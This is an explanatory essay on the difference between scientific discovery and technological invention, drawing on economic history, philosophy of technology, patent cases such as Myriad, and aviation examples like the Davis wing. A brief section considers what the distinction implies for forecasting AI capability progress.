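# Scientific discovery and technological invention, and what the difference says about how AI capabilities advance

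## What is the difference between a discovery and an invention?

A discovery is a newly found fact, regularity or explanation, while an invention is a new thing or method that performs a function. The planet Neptune existed long before astronomers found it in 1846, and DNA had its structure before anyone worked it out, but diesel engines and the sweetener aspartame did not exist until people made them. These examples come from Joel Mokyr's *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology* (2003). Mokyr, an economic historian who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, bases much of his work on this distinction.

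The economist Irving Siegel gives fuller definitions in *Scientific Discovery and the Rate of Invention* (1962). He defines a discovery as any new fact, principle, hypothesis, theory or law about natural phenomena, including human beings. An invention is a process or product that has a significantly novel feature, that people could use or sell, and that somebody has brought to "workable condition". Each word can refer to either the act or its result. Novelty means novelty to a nation or a civilisation, so a student who independently works out a known law has rediscovered it. Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter designs never got beyond drawings, so they did not meet the requirement of workable condition and were at most ideas for an invention.

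People also judge discoveries and inventions differently. Mokyr (1999), in *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, follows the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi in saying that knowledge of nature can be right or wrong, while an action can only succeed or fail. A false claim is therefore not a discovery, however useful people found it. For centuries physicians based treatments on the theory that four bodily fluids govern health, and nobody now says that they had discovered the four humours. (Siegel's inclusion of hypotheses is awkward for this reason, since a hypothesis may turn out to be false.) A device fails if it does not do its job, even if the theory behind it is sound. Devices can also succeed to different degrees, as when one printer works better than another.

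Mokyr records purists' objection that communities set their own standards for what counts as right, and that "successful" means nothing until somebody names a goal. The point about goals matters in practice, because aspirin is a good remedy for a headache but a poor choice for a patient with a stomach ulcer, and nobody could tell which judgement applies by studying the tablet alone. Unlike a judgement about Neptune's orbit, a judgement that an invention works always depends on a purpose.

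### Knowing that, and knowing how to

Discoveries and inventions correspond to two kinds of knowledge. Propositional knowledge is knowledge that something is so, such as that willow bark eases pain, and it can be true or false. Prescriptive knowledge is knowledge of how to get a result, such as how to make aspirin, which includes knowing which chemicals to combine, at what temperature and for how long, and how to purify what comes out. A procedure is neither true nor false, but it can work well or badly. A procedure for making aspirin, for example, can give a high or low yield and a clean or dirty product.

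Mokyr describes a technique as a set of instructions, like a cooking recipe or a piece of software, with steps of the form "if this happens, do that". No recipe is complete, because the cook must already know how much a cup is and when water is boiling. Mokyr calls this ability "competence". It differs from the knowledge needed to write the instructions, as playing a sonata differs from composing it.

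The pair loosely resembles Gilbert Ryle's 1949 distinction between knowing *that* and knowing *how*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes knowing how as knowledge that people have not put into words and perhaps cannot, such as the ability to ride a bicycle. Prescriptive knowledge includes such skills, but it also includes written instructions. Mokyr adds that Ryle doubted whether one could separate knowing that from knowing how within a single person's mind. They are easier to separate across a whole society, because the person who follows the instructions need not be the person who understands why they work. A patient can take aspirin without having heard of prostaglandins, the substances in the body whose production aspirin blocks, though a chemist who wants to design a painkiller with fewer side effects may well need to know about them.

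Any recipe can be turned into a proposition by asserting that it works. "This procedure yields aspirin" is true or false like any other claim, and Mokyr counts such statements as propositional knowledge. But the instruction itself is not a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "If one wants to achieve X, one should do Y", which has no truth value, with "If X is to be achieved, Y needs to be done", which has one. The exact relation between the two sentences is less clear. Georg Henrik von Wright, the philosopher from whom the contrast derives, wrote that he did not understand it.

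One piece of work can produce both kinds of knowledge. In the nineteenth century the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis realised that far fewer mothers died when doctors and other staff washed their hands. This pattern was a discovery, and the washing routine based on it was a method that worked. Semmelweis could not explain why it worked, because nobody had yet shown that the washing killed dangerous bacteria. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a background paper on Mokyr's award, suggests that people might have listened to his ideas sooner if he had had an explanation. Scientific theories are harder to classify. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, commenting on Siegel's paper, remarked that scientists may discover new objects or phenomena but "must invent new theories". The definitions therefore classify results, and are a poor guide to whether a person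 is a scientist or an inventor, or to what a laboratory does from day to day.

### Distinctions that people confuse with this one

Basic research aims at understanding, with no particular use in view, and applied research aims at a practical goal. Either kind can produce a discovery or an invention. In the early 1930s Karl Jansky, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was doing applied research, looking for the source of the static that disturbed radio telephone calls, when he discovered radio waves coming from the Milky Way. The physicist Ernest Lawrence invented the cyclotron, a particle accelerator, for basic research on the atomic nucleus. Still, it is natural to pair discovery with basic research and invention with applied research, as Siegel does. The doctrine that technology is applied science relies on this pairing, and so does the linear model, in which basic research comes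 first and products follow. Scholars dispute both doctrines, and neither follows from the definitions of discovery and invention.

Research requires more novelty than development because its aim is knowledge that nobody yet has. Development turns existing knowledge into a product, or into a cheaper or more reliable version of one. A car maker that fits a proven engine into a smaller chassis is doing development, but its engineers may still discover that a bracket cracks at a certain engine speed, and they may invent a new mounting to fix it. Because Siegel requires an invention to be in workable condition, some of what a company books as development is, by his definition, the last stage of inventing.

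Invention is also separate from diffusion, the spread of a technique to new users. Mokyr defines a discovery as the addition of knowledge that was not already in anyone's mind or in any book or other store, and diffusion as the passing on of knowledge that somebody already has. Diffusion can come decades after invention. Nicolas Leblanc worked out in France how to make soda from salt, a process that became the basis of the modern chemical industry, but British manufacturers took it up on a large scale only in the 1820s. Historians usually attribute the delay to a high British tax on salt, as Mokyr reports. After Parliament repealed the tax, output grew, and by the 1850s Britain made three times as much soda as France. The use of a technique can grow this much without any new invention. The economist Joseph Schumpeter made a similar distinction when he divided technical change into invention,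 innovation (the first commercial use) and imitation, though Siegel thought this sequence too coarse for modern conditions.

### Where patent law draws the line

Patent offices and courts have to decide, case by case, whether an applicant has invented something or only discovered it, because a patent lets its owner stop other people from making or using an invention for a limited time.

The European Patent Office's *Patentability* chapter sets out Article 52 of the European Patent Convention, under which patents are for inventions that are new, involve an inventive step and have an industrial application. Discoveries, scientific theories and mathematical methods do not count as inventions, but the Convention excludes them only "as such", so an invention that applies a discovery can still be patentable. The Office's *Guidelines for Examination* give the example of a known material found to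 withstand mechanical shock. The finding is a mere discovery because it has no technical effect by itself, but a railway sleeper made from the material could well be patentable.

The American patent statute offers a patent to whoever "invents or discovers" something new and useful, but courts have long held that laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas cannot be patented. They reason that these are the basic tools of scientific and technological work, and that patenting them would hinder other people's research. They also concede that every invention applies some law of nature, so applying the exclusion too broadly would leave nothing to patent.

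The best-known application of the rule concerns two human genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2. Certain mutations in these genes raise a woman's risk of breast cancer from 12 or 13 per cent to between 50 and 80 per cent. Myriad Genetics, an American company, found the genes' location and sequence, then patented the isolated genes and a synthetic form called complementary DNA, or cDNA. It used the patents to stop other laboratories, including one at the University of Pennsylvania, from offering tests. In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the cDNA could be patented but the isolated genes could not. The justices held that Myriad had found an important and useful gene, but that separating a gene from the material around it "is not an act of invention", even after years of costly searching. They contrasted the gene with the bacterium in *Diamond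 v. Chakrabarty* (1980), which was not found in nature because scientists had added genetic material to it so that it could break down crude oil.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the synthetic DNA, called cDNA, was eligible for a patent. A natural gene contains stretches that code for a protein and stretches that do not. To make cDNA, a technician starts with a molecule from which the cell has already cut the non-coding stretches, and uses it to build a DNA strand that has only the coding ones. Myriad's opponents argued that the order of the letters still comes from nature. The Court agreed but said that the technician "unquestionably creates something new". It made an exception for strands so short that they had no non-coding stretches to remove, because these could not be told apart from natural DNA.

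The hard question in the case was whether to treat an isolated gene as a molecule, which Myriad had made, or as information, which it had found. One appeals judge had sided with Myriad, reasoning that cutting DNA out of a chromosome breaks chemical bonds and so produces a molecule that does not occur in nature. The justices answered that Myriad's claims concerned the information in the sequence, which existed before Myriad isolated the gene. They pointed out that if the invention had been the exact molecule, a competitor could have escaped the patent by isolating the gene with one extra base pair attached.

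In Europe, by contrast, a gene found in nature may be patentable under the European Patent Office guidelines if the applicant shows a technical effect, such as its use in gene therapy. The American ruling left open the possibility of patents on new uses of the BRCA genes and new methods of handling them, but ruled them out for the isolated genes themselves. Judges and legislators weigh rewarding research against leaving other researchers free to build on it, so their decisions are weak evidence about any deeper difference between finding and making. The decisions do show that the distinction is workable in most cases and that a few require a policy decision.

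American courts still apply the test. In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that host cells carrying DNA combined from different biological sources were eligible for patents because they differ markedly from anything in nature, according to White & Case's *Federal Circuit clarifies patent-eligibility under 35 U.S.C. § 101*. A bill in Congress, which had its first hearing before the full Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2026, would replace the judge-made exclusions with a list in the statute, according to A&O Shearman's *The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act* (2026). Earlier versions would have overturned the Myriad decision outright, according to IPWatchdog's *Tillis Signals Willingness to Tweak PERA Amid Gene Patenting Concerns* (2026), but the current one would not. Peschin (2026), a witness at the hearing, told the committee in writing that an unmodified human gene would stay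 unpatentable even after isolation.

### AI terms, and what is at stake for forecasts

Applying the distinction to artificial intelligence requires some vocabulary. An AI *model* is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data as numbers and produces text, images or actions. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. *Training* automatically adjusts those parameters, over a huge number of examples or attempts, until the outputs score better by some measure. *Compute* is the amount of calculation that developers use to train, run or experiment on models. A *capability* is a kind of task that an AI system can do when suitably prompted, equipped or trained, such as translating Finnish or finding the fault in a computer program. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring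 rule, which researchers use to measure capabilities and compare models. A high score is evidence of a capability but not proof, because the answers may have been in the training data.

Any forecast of AI progress assumes something about whether new capabilities come mainly from inventions or from discoveries. If they come mainly from inventions, such as better training methods, developers can use a method as soon as it works, even if nobody can explain it, and the pace depends on how quickly people or AI systems can devise and test methods. If progress depends instead on discoveries, such as why one training method succeeds where another fails, even many ingenious proposals will not help much until somebody runs the experiments that separate true explanations from false ones. Testing methods also takes compute, so the difference is one of degree, but it could be large.

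Mokyr argues that a technique is hard to extend when people know that it works but not why. *The New Knowledge Economy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites his example of smallpox vaccination, which Edward Jenner introduced in 1796 and which led to no further vaccines until germ theory arrived about a century later. If AI methods are like early vaccination, progress could stall after a run of successes because nobody can explain them. If AI systems also get good at finding explanations, knowledge of what works and knowledge of why it works could each speed up the other. The Nobel Prize background paper mentions this second possibility in one sentence and does not estimate the size of the effect. A forecaster who adds up all research output as one quantity assumes that the mix of these two kinds of knowledge makes no difference.

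## Does technology have knowledge of its own, or does it apply science?

Engineers use a great deal of physics and chemistry, and many philosophers once assumed that technology contained no other knowledge. If they were right, prescriptive knowledge (how to get a result) comes from propositional knowledge (how things are), and an inventor needs only the right laws and a purpose. Otherwise, a society could know all the relevant science and still be unable to make the device it wants. In 1966 the journal *Technology and Culture* published papers by Mario Bunge, Henryk Skolimowski and Joseph Agassi, who gave three different answers to the question of whether technology has knowledge of its own.

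### Bunge's case for applied science

Bunge (1966), in *Technology as Applied Science*, divided research by its aim into pure (or basic) science and applied science, and placed technology with applied science. In an example from Bunge that Radder (2019) quotes in *Science, Technology, and the Science-Technology Relationship*, the study of cells is pure science and cancer research is applied science. Bunge excluded skills that rest on neither scientific theory nor scientific method, so by his definition Roman engineering and medieval farming were crafts rather than technologies.

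Historians have objected that people developed steam engines, mechanical clocks and many ways of working metal without using scientific theory. Radder notes that a defender of Bunge could classify these as crafts too, rather than technology, or say that their makers used the method of science without its theories. The first reply makes the thesis true by definition and limits it to technology that everyone already agrees is science-based.

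Bunge also distinguished two kinds of technological theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A substantive theory is about the thing that people act on, and it largely applies existing science, as a theory of wings applies the physics of fluids. An operative theory is about the action itself, such as how an airline should schedule its aircraft. Pure science does not supply operative theories, so applied researchers have to create them, though they use scientific methods such as building simplified models. Even on Bunge's account, then, technologists have some theories of their own, and his claim is weaker than the slogan "technology is applied science" suggests.

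He nevertheless ranked scientific laws above technological rules. A law describes what happens, and if it is true, it can justify a rule by explaining why following the rule works, but the fact that a rule works cannot justify a law.

Bunge's example is the telescope. A designer decides where to put the lenses using geometrical optics, which treats light as travelling in straight lines. The theory predicts, for instance, that a main lens with a focal length of 1,000 millimetres and an eyepiece of 25 millimetres will magnify 40 times. Geometrical optics is false, because light is a wave that spreads slightly when it passes through an opening, but telescopes designed with it still work. Making one also takes craft skills, such as lens grinding, that do not come from theory. So a good telescope does not show that the theory behind its design is true.

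The wave theory explains why geometrical optics, though false, is good enough: a wavelength of visible light is tiny compared with a lens. It also shows where geometrical optics fails. In geometrical optics a perfect lens focuses a star to a point, but in wave optics the image is a small disc with an angular radius of about 1.22 times the wavelength divided by the diameter of the lens. For a lens 10 centimetres across, this is about 1.4 seconds of arc, and the images of two stars closer together than that blur into one, however carefully the maker grinds the glass. The wave theory therefore both justifies the rule and limits it, as Bunge's ranking requires.

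The example is weaker evidence that technology contains a different kind of knowledge, because scientists' predictions can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the planets fairly well while believing that everything circled the Earth. Scientists differ from designers in what they do about the error. A scientist looks for cases in which rival theories give different predictions, whereas a designer can ignore any error too small to affect the device. *On Structural Differences Between Science and Engineering* (Poser, 1998) gives the example of cars, for which classical mechanics is good enough even though relativity is more accurate. Car designers do not intend their predictions to test either theory.

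### What is, and what is to be

Skolimowski thought technology quite different from science, because science concerns what is and technology concerns what is to be. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, drew nearly the same contrast in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), where scientists study how things are and engineers consider how things ought to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that earlier philosophers paid so little attention to this difference because many of them regarded knowledge as a system of statements and expected that any claim in technology could also appear in science.

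The contrast describes aims well, but it is weaker evidence for a separate kind of knowledge. An engineer's claim that a planned bridge would carry 40 tonnes is about something that does not exist, yet it is true or false and rests on ordinary mechanics. Astronomers also make claims about things that do not exist yet, such as next century's eclipses. Poser describes an engineer who wants to build a fusion reactor and asks a plasma physicist whether a certain high-energy state is possible. The physicist then asks an astrophysicist whether that state has ever occurred in the universe. All three can use the same answer, and Poser concludes that they differ in their intentions.

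Engineers cannot derive the 40-tonne requirement from mechanics, because it depends on the traffic that people want the bridge to carry. Simon's "ought" applies to this requirement because it is a choice of goal, though engineers may need considerable experience to choose it well.

### Why laws do not lead straight to inventions

Agassi complained that philosophers had merged applied science with invention. He argued that technology includes both, along with putting their results into use and maintaining existing equipment. He found the distinction in H. Stafford Hatfield's *The Inventor and His World*. On this view, applied scientists deduce what known laws imply for a particular case, while invention is more like finding a needle in a haystack. Hatfield was thinking of cases such as the search for catalysts, the substances that speed up chemical reactions. Miller (2023) recalls in *Putting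 Science to Work* that Hatfield asked in 1948 whether anyone had ever used the many volumes of theory to find the right catalyst.

David Miller, a philosopher who follows Karl Popper, gives a logical reason for the difficulty. Most scientific laws have the form "whenever cause A happens, effect C follows", so someone who knows the law and knows that A has happened can deduce C. An inventor knows the desired effect and needs a cause that will produce it, but no rule of deduction leads from the law and C back to A. Miller compares the inventor to a person who can hum a tune and wants its name, but has only a catalogue that lists tunes by name. In principle one could write out the consequences of a theory until a useful one turned up, but nearly all of them would be worthless, so in practice somebody has to guess A.

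Theory becomes useful once there is a guess to examine. If theory shows that a proposed design would have an unacceptable result, an engineer can reject it without building it. Engineers can use mechanics to show that a bridge would collapse, for example, but only after someone has sketched the bridge. Similarly, the finding that viruses cause the common cold suggests that antibiotics will not cure it, but does not provide a treatment that works. Miller concludes that science can be used to criticize technological proposals but not to construct them. He reports asking several engineers how to design a purely mechanical device that moves an object along a track and then returns it rapidly to the start. They all knew classical mechanics well, but only one gave an adequate answer.

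Some laws do work in both directions. The time *t* that a simple pendulum takes to swing out and back depends on its length *l* and the acceleration due to gravity *g*:

*t* = 2π√(*l*/*g*), and therefore *l* = *gt*²/4π².

A clockmaker who wants a pendulum with a two-second period can calculate that it must be just under a metre long. Miller treats cases like this, where theory gives the design directly, as unusual. But designers can also use a theory to compare many candidates quickly, as when a computer calculates the drag of thousands of wing shapes and keeps the best. Miller could fairly describe this as guessing and eliminating. Still, when designers can eliminate bad guesses quickly, the guesses need not be very good, so theory can contribute much to an invention even if it is used only to rule guesses out.

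The history of the telescope supports Miller. Opticians made the first telescopes by experimenting with spectacle lenses, and lens grinders and instrument makers made most of the improvements. Theoretical knowledge also did not always help people foresee an invention. Ernest Rutherford, who proposed the nuclear theory of the atom, said publicly in 1933 that anyone who expected power from atoms was talking "moonshine".

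Miller accepts that engineers now use theory all the time in fields such as nuclear power and biotechnology, but he sees no reason why people could not have developed today's sophisticated devices by trial and error, "though much more slowly". He therefore concedes that theory makes invention much faster. This matters for explaining the pace of invention, which Mokyr attributes partly to the epistemic base, the propositional knowledge of why a technique works.

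Miller's argument is about how people arrive at an invention and leaves open what kind of knowledge they have afterwards. The finding that A brings about C is an ordinary general claim, which Miller himself calls an empirical law. Scientists also have to guess, because they cannot deduce a new theory from observations. Miller thinks science and technology are alike in this respect.

### Skill, and how a device works

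Skill is a better candidate for a separate kind of knowledge. Ryle argued that knowing how to do something cannot consist of knowing propositions about it. If people could act intelligently only by first considering a proposition, they could never begin. Considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly, so they would first have to consider another proposition, and another before that.

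Michael Polanyi used the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by steering towards the side on which the bicycle is falling. At a given angle of lean, a cyclist going half as fast must make the curve four times as tight. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. Aircraft factories depended on similar skills. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, found that the mechanics who riveted aluminium skins onto aircraft had to develop a feel for how much pressure to apply.

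A skill is a different kind of knowledge from a law, but scientists have skills too. A chemist needs practice to purify a compound, and Radder points out that experimenters design and build apparatus much as engineers do.

Polanyi's other contribution, the operational principle, is closer to the centre of technology. It is the way a device's parts together achieve its function. In 1809 the English engineer George Cayley set out the principle of the modern aeroplane, in which a rigid surface supports the weight while an engine drives it through the air. Inventors who copied birds had expected flapping wings to do both jobs. Polanyi argued that physics and chemistry alone cannot reveal such a principle. A complete list of the positions and motions of a clock's atoms would not include the fact that the clock is for telling the time, or that it runs slow, because the atoms in a slow clock obey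 the same laws as those in an accurate one. A physicist can explain why the clock is slow only after somebody has specified what it should do.

Polanyi was right that engineers need concepts, such as function and failure, that physicists can do without. Biologists need them too, since they describe the heart by its function when they call it a pump. Cayley's principle can also be stated as a claim that is true or false, that a rigid wing moving fast enough will support a weight. An operational principle therefore includes propositional knowledge, but nobody could derive that knowledge from the laws of physics without a purpose in mind.

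### Vincenti's six categories

The historian Edwin Layton argued in "Technology as Knowledge" (1974) that technology is a body of knowledge and that design is the common element in it. He quoted the philosopher Alexandre Koyré, who had called technology a system of thought based on common sense. According to *Empirical Studies*, a chapter on this research, Koyré also held that scientific knowledge must be transformed before engineers can use it. In *Technology and Science, or "Vive La Petite Difference"* (1977), Layton called science and technology strikingly similar to a first approximation, but added that small differences can be very significant. In *The Mind's Eye* (1977), Ferguson drew attention to thinking in pictures, which designers and craftsmen had used to settle the shapes and dimensions of many everyday objects without deriving them from science.

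Vincenti's *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) is the best-known inventory of technology's own knowledge. Vincenti considered technology "an autonomous body of knowledge" (quoted in Schmidt, 2008) and divided the knowledge that designers use into six categories. *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, 2025) lists the categories and their subdivisions. The history of flight includes an example of each category.

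| Category | What engineers know | Example from aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | A device's operational principle and its usual layout | Rigid wings give lift while an engine gives thrust, and the tail normally sits behind the wing |
| Criteria and specifications | Which qualities matter, and what values to require | How hard a pilot should have to pull the control stick to produce a given acceleration |
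| Theoretical tools | Mathematics, physical theories and concepts for calculating | A method for working out an engine's thrust from the air that enters and leaves it |
| Quantitative data | Measurements and recommended values | Tables of propeller performance from wind-tunnel tests |
| Practical considerations | Lessons from manufacture, use and repair | Thin metal sheet and thick metal sheet need different methods of flush riveting |
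| Design instrumentalities | Procedures, ways of thinking and judgement | Treating a wing's outline from above and its cross-section as separate problems |

Control-volume analysis, the method engineers use to calculate thrust, shows what Vincenti meant by a theoretical tool. An engineer imagines a closed boundary around the engine and counts only what crosses it, without following the complicated flow inside. In the simplest case, thrust is the mass of air passing through each second multiplied by its increase in speed. An engine that takes in 100 kilograms of air per second at 200 metres per second and expels it at 600 produces 40,000 newtons of thrust. Vincenti found that physics textbooks of the period left this method out because physicists had little need for it. Yet it relies on the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, which every physicist accepts, so it is the same kind of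 knowledge as physics, in a form that suits a designer.

Criteria and specifications are harder to find in science. A stable aeroplane tends to return to steady flight after a disturbance, but stability also makes it harder to manoeuvre. Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* describes the choice between stability and manoeuvrability as an ill-defined problem that involved the pilot's feeling of ease. Engineers solved it by measuring how a range of aircraft behaved in flight and comparing the measurements with pilots' opinions. The claim that pilots prefer a certain response is propositional knowledge about people as much as aircraft. Requiring that response in the next aircraft is a decision, and its success depends on whether pilots can fly that aircraft.

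Stacey and colleagues argue that Vincenti's list has no proper place for explicit methods, such as the step-by-step procedure engineers use to list the ways a component could fail and rate how likely and how serious each failure would be. They propose a seventh category for these methods, which they regard as prescriptive knowledge that one engineer can teach to another. But they add that scientific methods, such as procedures for sequencing DNA, have similar characteristics. The seventh category is therefore knowledge that engineering shares with science.

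### The Davis wing

The shape of a wing's cross-section, or aerofoil, affects the wing's lift and drag. Designers often found good shapes by trial and error. In 1922 Colonel Virginius Clark took a German aerofoil from the First World War and reshaped it so that the rear 70 per cent of its underside was flat, according to Flying. The result, the Clark Y, was popular partly because a flat underside made wings easier to build. By the 1930s most American designers instead chose from a catalogue of shapes whose properties the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal agency, had measured in wind tunnels. The catalogue had 78 shapes, according to War on the Rocks.

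The Consolidated Aircraft Corporation of San Diego chose an aerofoil by a lone inventor, David R. Davis, for its B-24 bomber. Vincenti reconstructed how this happened in *The Davis Wing and the Problem of Airfoil Design* (1986). Davis had been thinking about the sideways force on a spinning object moving through air, and he wrote a set of equations with constants that he could set to any value. Each choice produced a different wing shape. Vincenti judged the equations ingenious but found that they had no valid basis in the physics of fluids.

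Davis had no wind tunnel, so he borrowed a large Packard car, fixed a flat board on top and mounted his model wings upright above it. As the car sped along lonely roads (or, in another version, an abandoned railway), he photographed gauges that showed the air pressure at points on the wing. He tested various shapes this way between 1935 and 1937, then decided that finding the best one would take the rest of his life. He later said that he had sat in a chair for three days and concluded "on theoretical grounds", which he did not explain, that the constants should be plus one and minus one.

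In August and September 1937, the wind tunnel staff at the California Institute of Technology tested a model of Davis's wing against one of Consolidated's own design. At the lift needed for long-range cruising, the Davis model had about 10 per cent less drag. It also gained 7 to 13 per cent more lift per degree of tilt than most of the wings the staff had tested before. Clark Millikan, who reported the results, wrote that the staff had at first suspected an experimental error. They measured both models again and retested the Davis wing twice, with almost identical results. They also polished the Consolidated model to the same finish, in case its rougher surface explained the difference, but it still showed nothing unusual.

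Millikan could not explain the difference, and he worried that it might come from the small size of the models rather than their shape. Consolidated used the aerofoil anyway, and the B-24 became the most numerous bomber of the Second World War. DreeseCode, which makes software for aerofoil design, cites Vincenti's book for the later explanation that, unknown to Davis, his shape encouraged the thin layer of air next to the wing to flow smoothly, which reduces friction. How much the bombers benefited is less certain, because ordinary wings are rougher than polished models and roughness disturbs smooth flow. Davis's aerofoil had little effect on later wing design.

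Davis invented a wing that worked in a wind tunnel without a correct theory of why, so a designer does not have to start from a true law. But the drag figures were ordinary measurements, and the physics of fluids later explained them, so the episode is not evidence that engineering has its own kind of truth. The pressure to decide was more particular to engineering. Consolidated had to choose a wing before anyone understood the results, whereas a physicist could have left the question open.

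### Testing a theory for designers

Vincenti himself had worked on a case where engineers had a good theory but needed to know whether designers could rely on it. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes wind-tunnel tests he directed at NACA's Ames laboratory in California between 1946 and 1948. Allen Puckett, of the California Institute of Technology, had used a theory that ignored friction to calculate the drag of triangular wings at supersonic speeds. The wings were thickest along a ridge, and he calculated that moving the ridge well forward would greatly reduce the drag.

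The Ames team built one wing with its ridge 20 per cent of the way from front to back and another with its ridge at 50 per cent, and tested them at 1.53 times the speed of sound. The first should have had less drag, but it had more. The team suspected friction, which is greater where the air next to the surface is turbulent than where it is smooth. To find out where each kind of flow occurred, they spent about a month adapting a British technique. They sprayed the wings black, coated them with a liquid that was mainly glycerine, and ran the tunnel for up to 20 minutes. Turbulent air dried the surface faster, so when the team dusted the wings with talcum powder and blew on them, the powder stayed only where the flow had been smooth. The flow was smooth over about three-quarters of the wing with the ridge in the middle, but only about a quarter of the other. Moving the ridge forward had reduced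 pressure drag but increased friction drag.

A physicist could have done the same experiment, and Vincenti agrees that people could plausibly see it as science if they disregarded its purpose. He calls it engineering science and compares it with Polanyi's systematic technology, which researchers can pursue like pure science but which would "lose all interest" if the device stopped being useful. The results were the same kind of propositional knowledge that a physicist produces, but the needs of aircraft designers determined which wings the team tested and how accurate the theory had to be.

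## Can a firm line between science and technology be drawn?

The wing tests at Ames looked like physics but served aircraft designers, so the case for calling them engineering rests on their purpose. Hans Radder, a philosopher of science, doubts that purpose or any other single feature can separate science from technology. In *Science, Technology, and the Science-Technology Relationship*, he argues that the two differ in several ways, but only by degree.

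### Defining them by aim or by name

On one definition, scientists aim for knowledge and technologists aim for things with a useful function. But plenty of knowledge is not scientific, so some philosophers have narrowed the aim of science to theoretical knowledge that explains. This narrower definition excludes much of botanists' work classifying plants, as well as experiments that measure something before anyone has a theory of it. It is also disputed. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that scientists aim for theories that fit what people can observe, and that explanation is only a practical extra.

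The aim of technology is no easier to state. Between 1947 and 1972, researchers at the laboratories of Philips, the Dutch electronics company, did not always have an immediate application in mind. If their work counts as technology because uses could emerge later, so does much ordinary science. Scientists applying for grants now routinely have to describe the possible benefits to society. Radder thinks that only one part of this definition survives, an orientation towards social usefulness, and that it is stronger in technology but also present in science.

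The other way is to study whatever people call science or technology. This is a useful check on philosophers who state the aim of either without looking at what people do, but it cannot work alone. Radder imagines a visit to an Institute for Biomedical Science, where cleaners clean toilets, directors hold meetings, caterers serve lunch and researchers write articles. A visitor who chooses to study the articles rather than the lunches already has some idea of what science is. Names also vary between languages and periods. The German word *Wissenschaft* covers the humanities as well as the sciences, and physicists used to call their subject natural philosophy.

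Radder therefore recommends starting with a rough idea of each activity, studying the cases it picks out, and revising the idea where it fits badly. Shapere (1998), in *Building on What We Have Learned*, also begins with rough definitions, in which science seeks a theoretical understanding of what people find out about the world and technology constructs machines, instruments and other material structures. Shapere doesn't look for a permanent essence because science, technology and the relation between them have all changed. Before the late nineteenth century, scientists mostly studied subjects such as gases and salts in isolation, and an outsider's invention could open a new field. Modern theories are broad and detailed enough that physicists can use them to work out which apparatus they need next. Some electronic devices depend on quantum tunnelling, in which a particle crosses a barrier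 it doesn't have enough energy to climb, and Shapere points out that no inventor, however clever, could have thought of this before quantum mechanics. A boundary that suited the science of 1800 may therefore not suit science today.

### What experimenters share with engineers

Layton and others proposed that design distinguishes technology from science. Radder's first objection is that experimenters design things too. The physicists who found the Higgs boson in 2012 had spent many years designing and building the detectors that recorded it. Design therefore does not separate technology from experimental science, though Radder accepts that it separates technology from theoretical science.

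A second proposal is that technologists prescribe while scientists describe. The philosopher Wybo Houkes suggested that recommendations about how to use an artefact and what it requires may be specific to technology. But scientists also write instructions in laboratory protocols, for example to heat a sample to a certain temperature, wait an hour and rinse it twice. Other laboratories could not reproduce their results without them.

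Radder analyses what an experimenter has to control. An experiment joins an object of study to some apparatus, and this combined system interacts with its surroundings. Some interactions are required, such as the cooling that keeps a sample at 100 kelvin (about −173 °C). Others are forbidden, such as stray radio waves that would disturb the measurement. The rest, often including gravity, are allowed because they make no difference. Experimenters may not know at first which interactions belong in which group, and finding out is a large part of their work. The same analysis fits a technology such as a kitchen freezer, which requires a steady supply of electricity, will not work properly with its door open, and is unaffected by the colour of the walls.

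Radder's third argument is that scientists test theories using procedures that Bunge himself regarded as typical of technology. Bunge had contrasted the scientist's search for true laws with the technologist's search for rules that work. Radder replies that nobody can compare a fundamental theory directly with measurements. Physicists worked out the basic structure of quantum mechanics between 1925 and 1927, but to test it on a crystal or a laser, they first have to develop it into a model of that object. This requires rules of thumb, approximations that make the mathematics manageable, and computer simulations. When physicists cannot calculate a quantity from the theory, they often choose the value that fits the results of other experiments.

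The philosopher Nancy Cartwright found a good example in laser physics. An atom emits light at particular frequencies, which appear as lines in its spectrum. No line is perfectly sharp, even for an undisturbed atom, because the atom stays in its excited state for only a short time. If the average time is *τ*, the width of the line is

Δ*ν* = 1/(2π*τ*).

For the yellow light of sodium, *τ* is about 16 billionths of a second, so the line is about 10 million hertz wide, or one part in 50 million of the light's frequency. Physicists call this natural broadening, and Cartwright counted at least six models of it in use. Each model suits only a few kinds of experiment, and physicists treat them as complementary tools. Radder concludes that a physicist who tests quantum mechanics with a laser is doing much the same thing as an engineer who tests an amplifier's design.

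Science and technology use similar methods, but scientists may pursue an error that a designer can ignore, as with the telescope. In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford measured a tiny gap between two energy levels of hydrogen that the best theory of the time predicted would be equal. Almost no engineer then needed to know about the gap, but theorists rebuilt their account of light and matter to explain it.

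Radder's argument is about scientific and technological activities, and it does not show that their results are alike. The same physicists invented the Higgs detectors and discovered that the particle exists.

### What changes outside the laboratory

Experiments and technologies both need control, but a technology usually has to work for much longer, in many more places, and in surroundings that nobody has prepared for it. In December 2022, physicists at the National Ignition Facility in California obtained 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a target after lasers had delivered 2.05 megajoules to it. A power station of this type would have to do this several times a second for years. An experimental AIDS vaccine may succeed in a test tube but fail in patients. Radder complains that scientists keep treating experimental success as a guarantee that a technology will work, sometimes to please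 the organisations that fund them.

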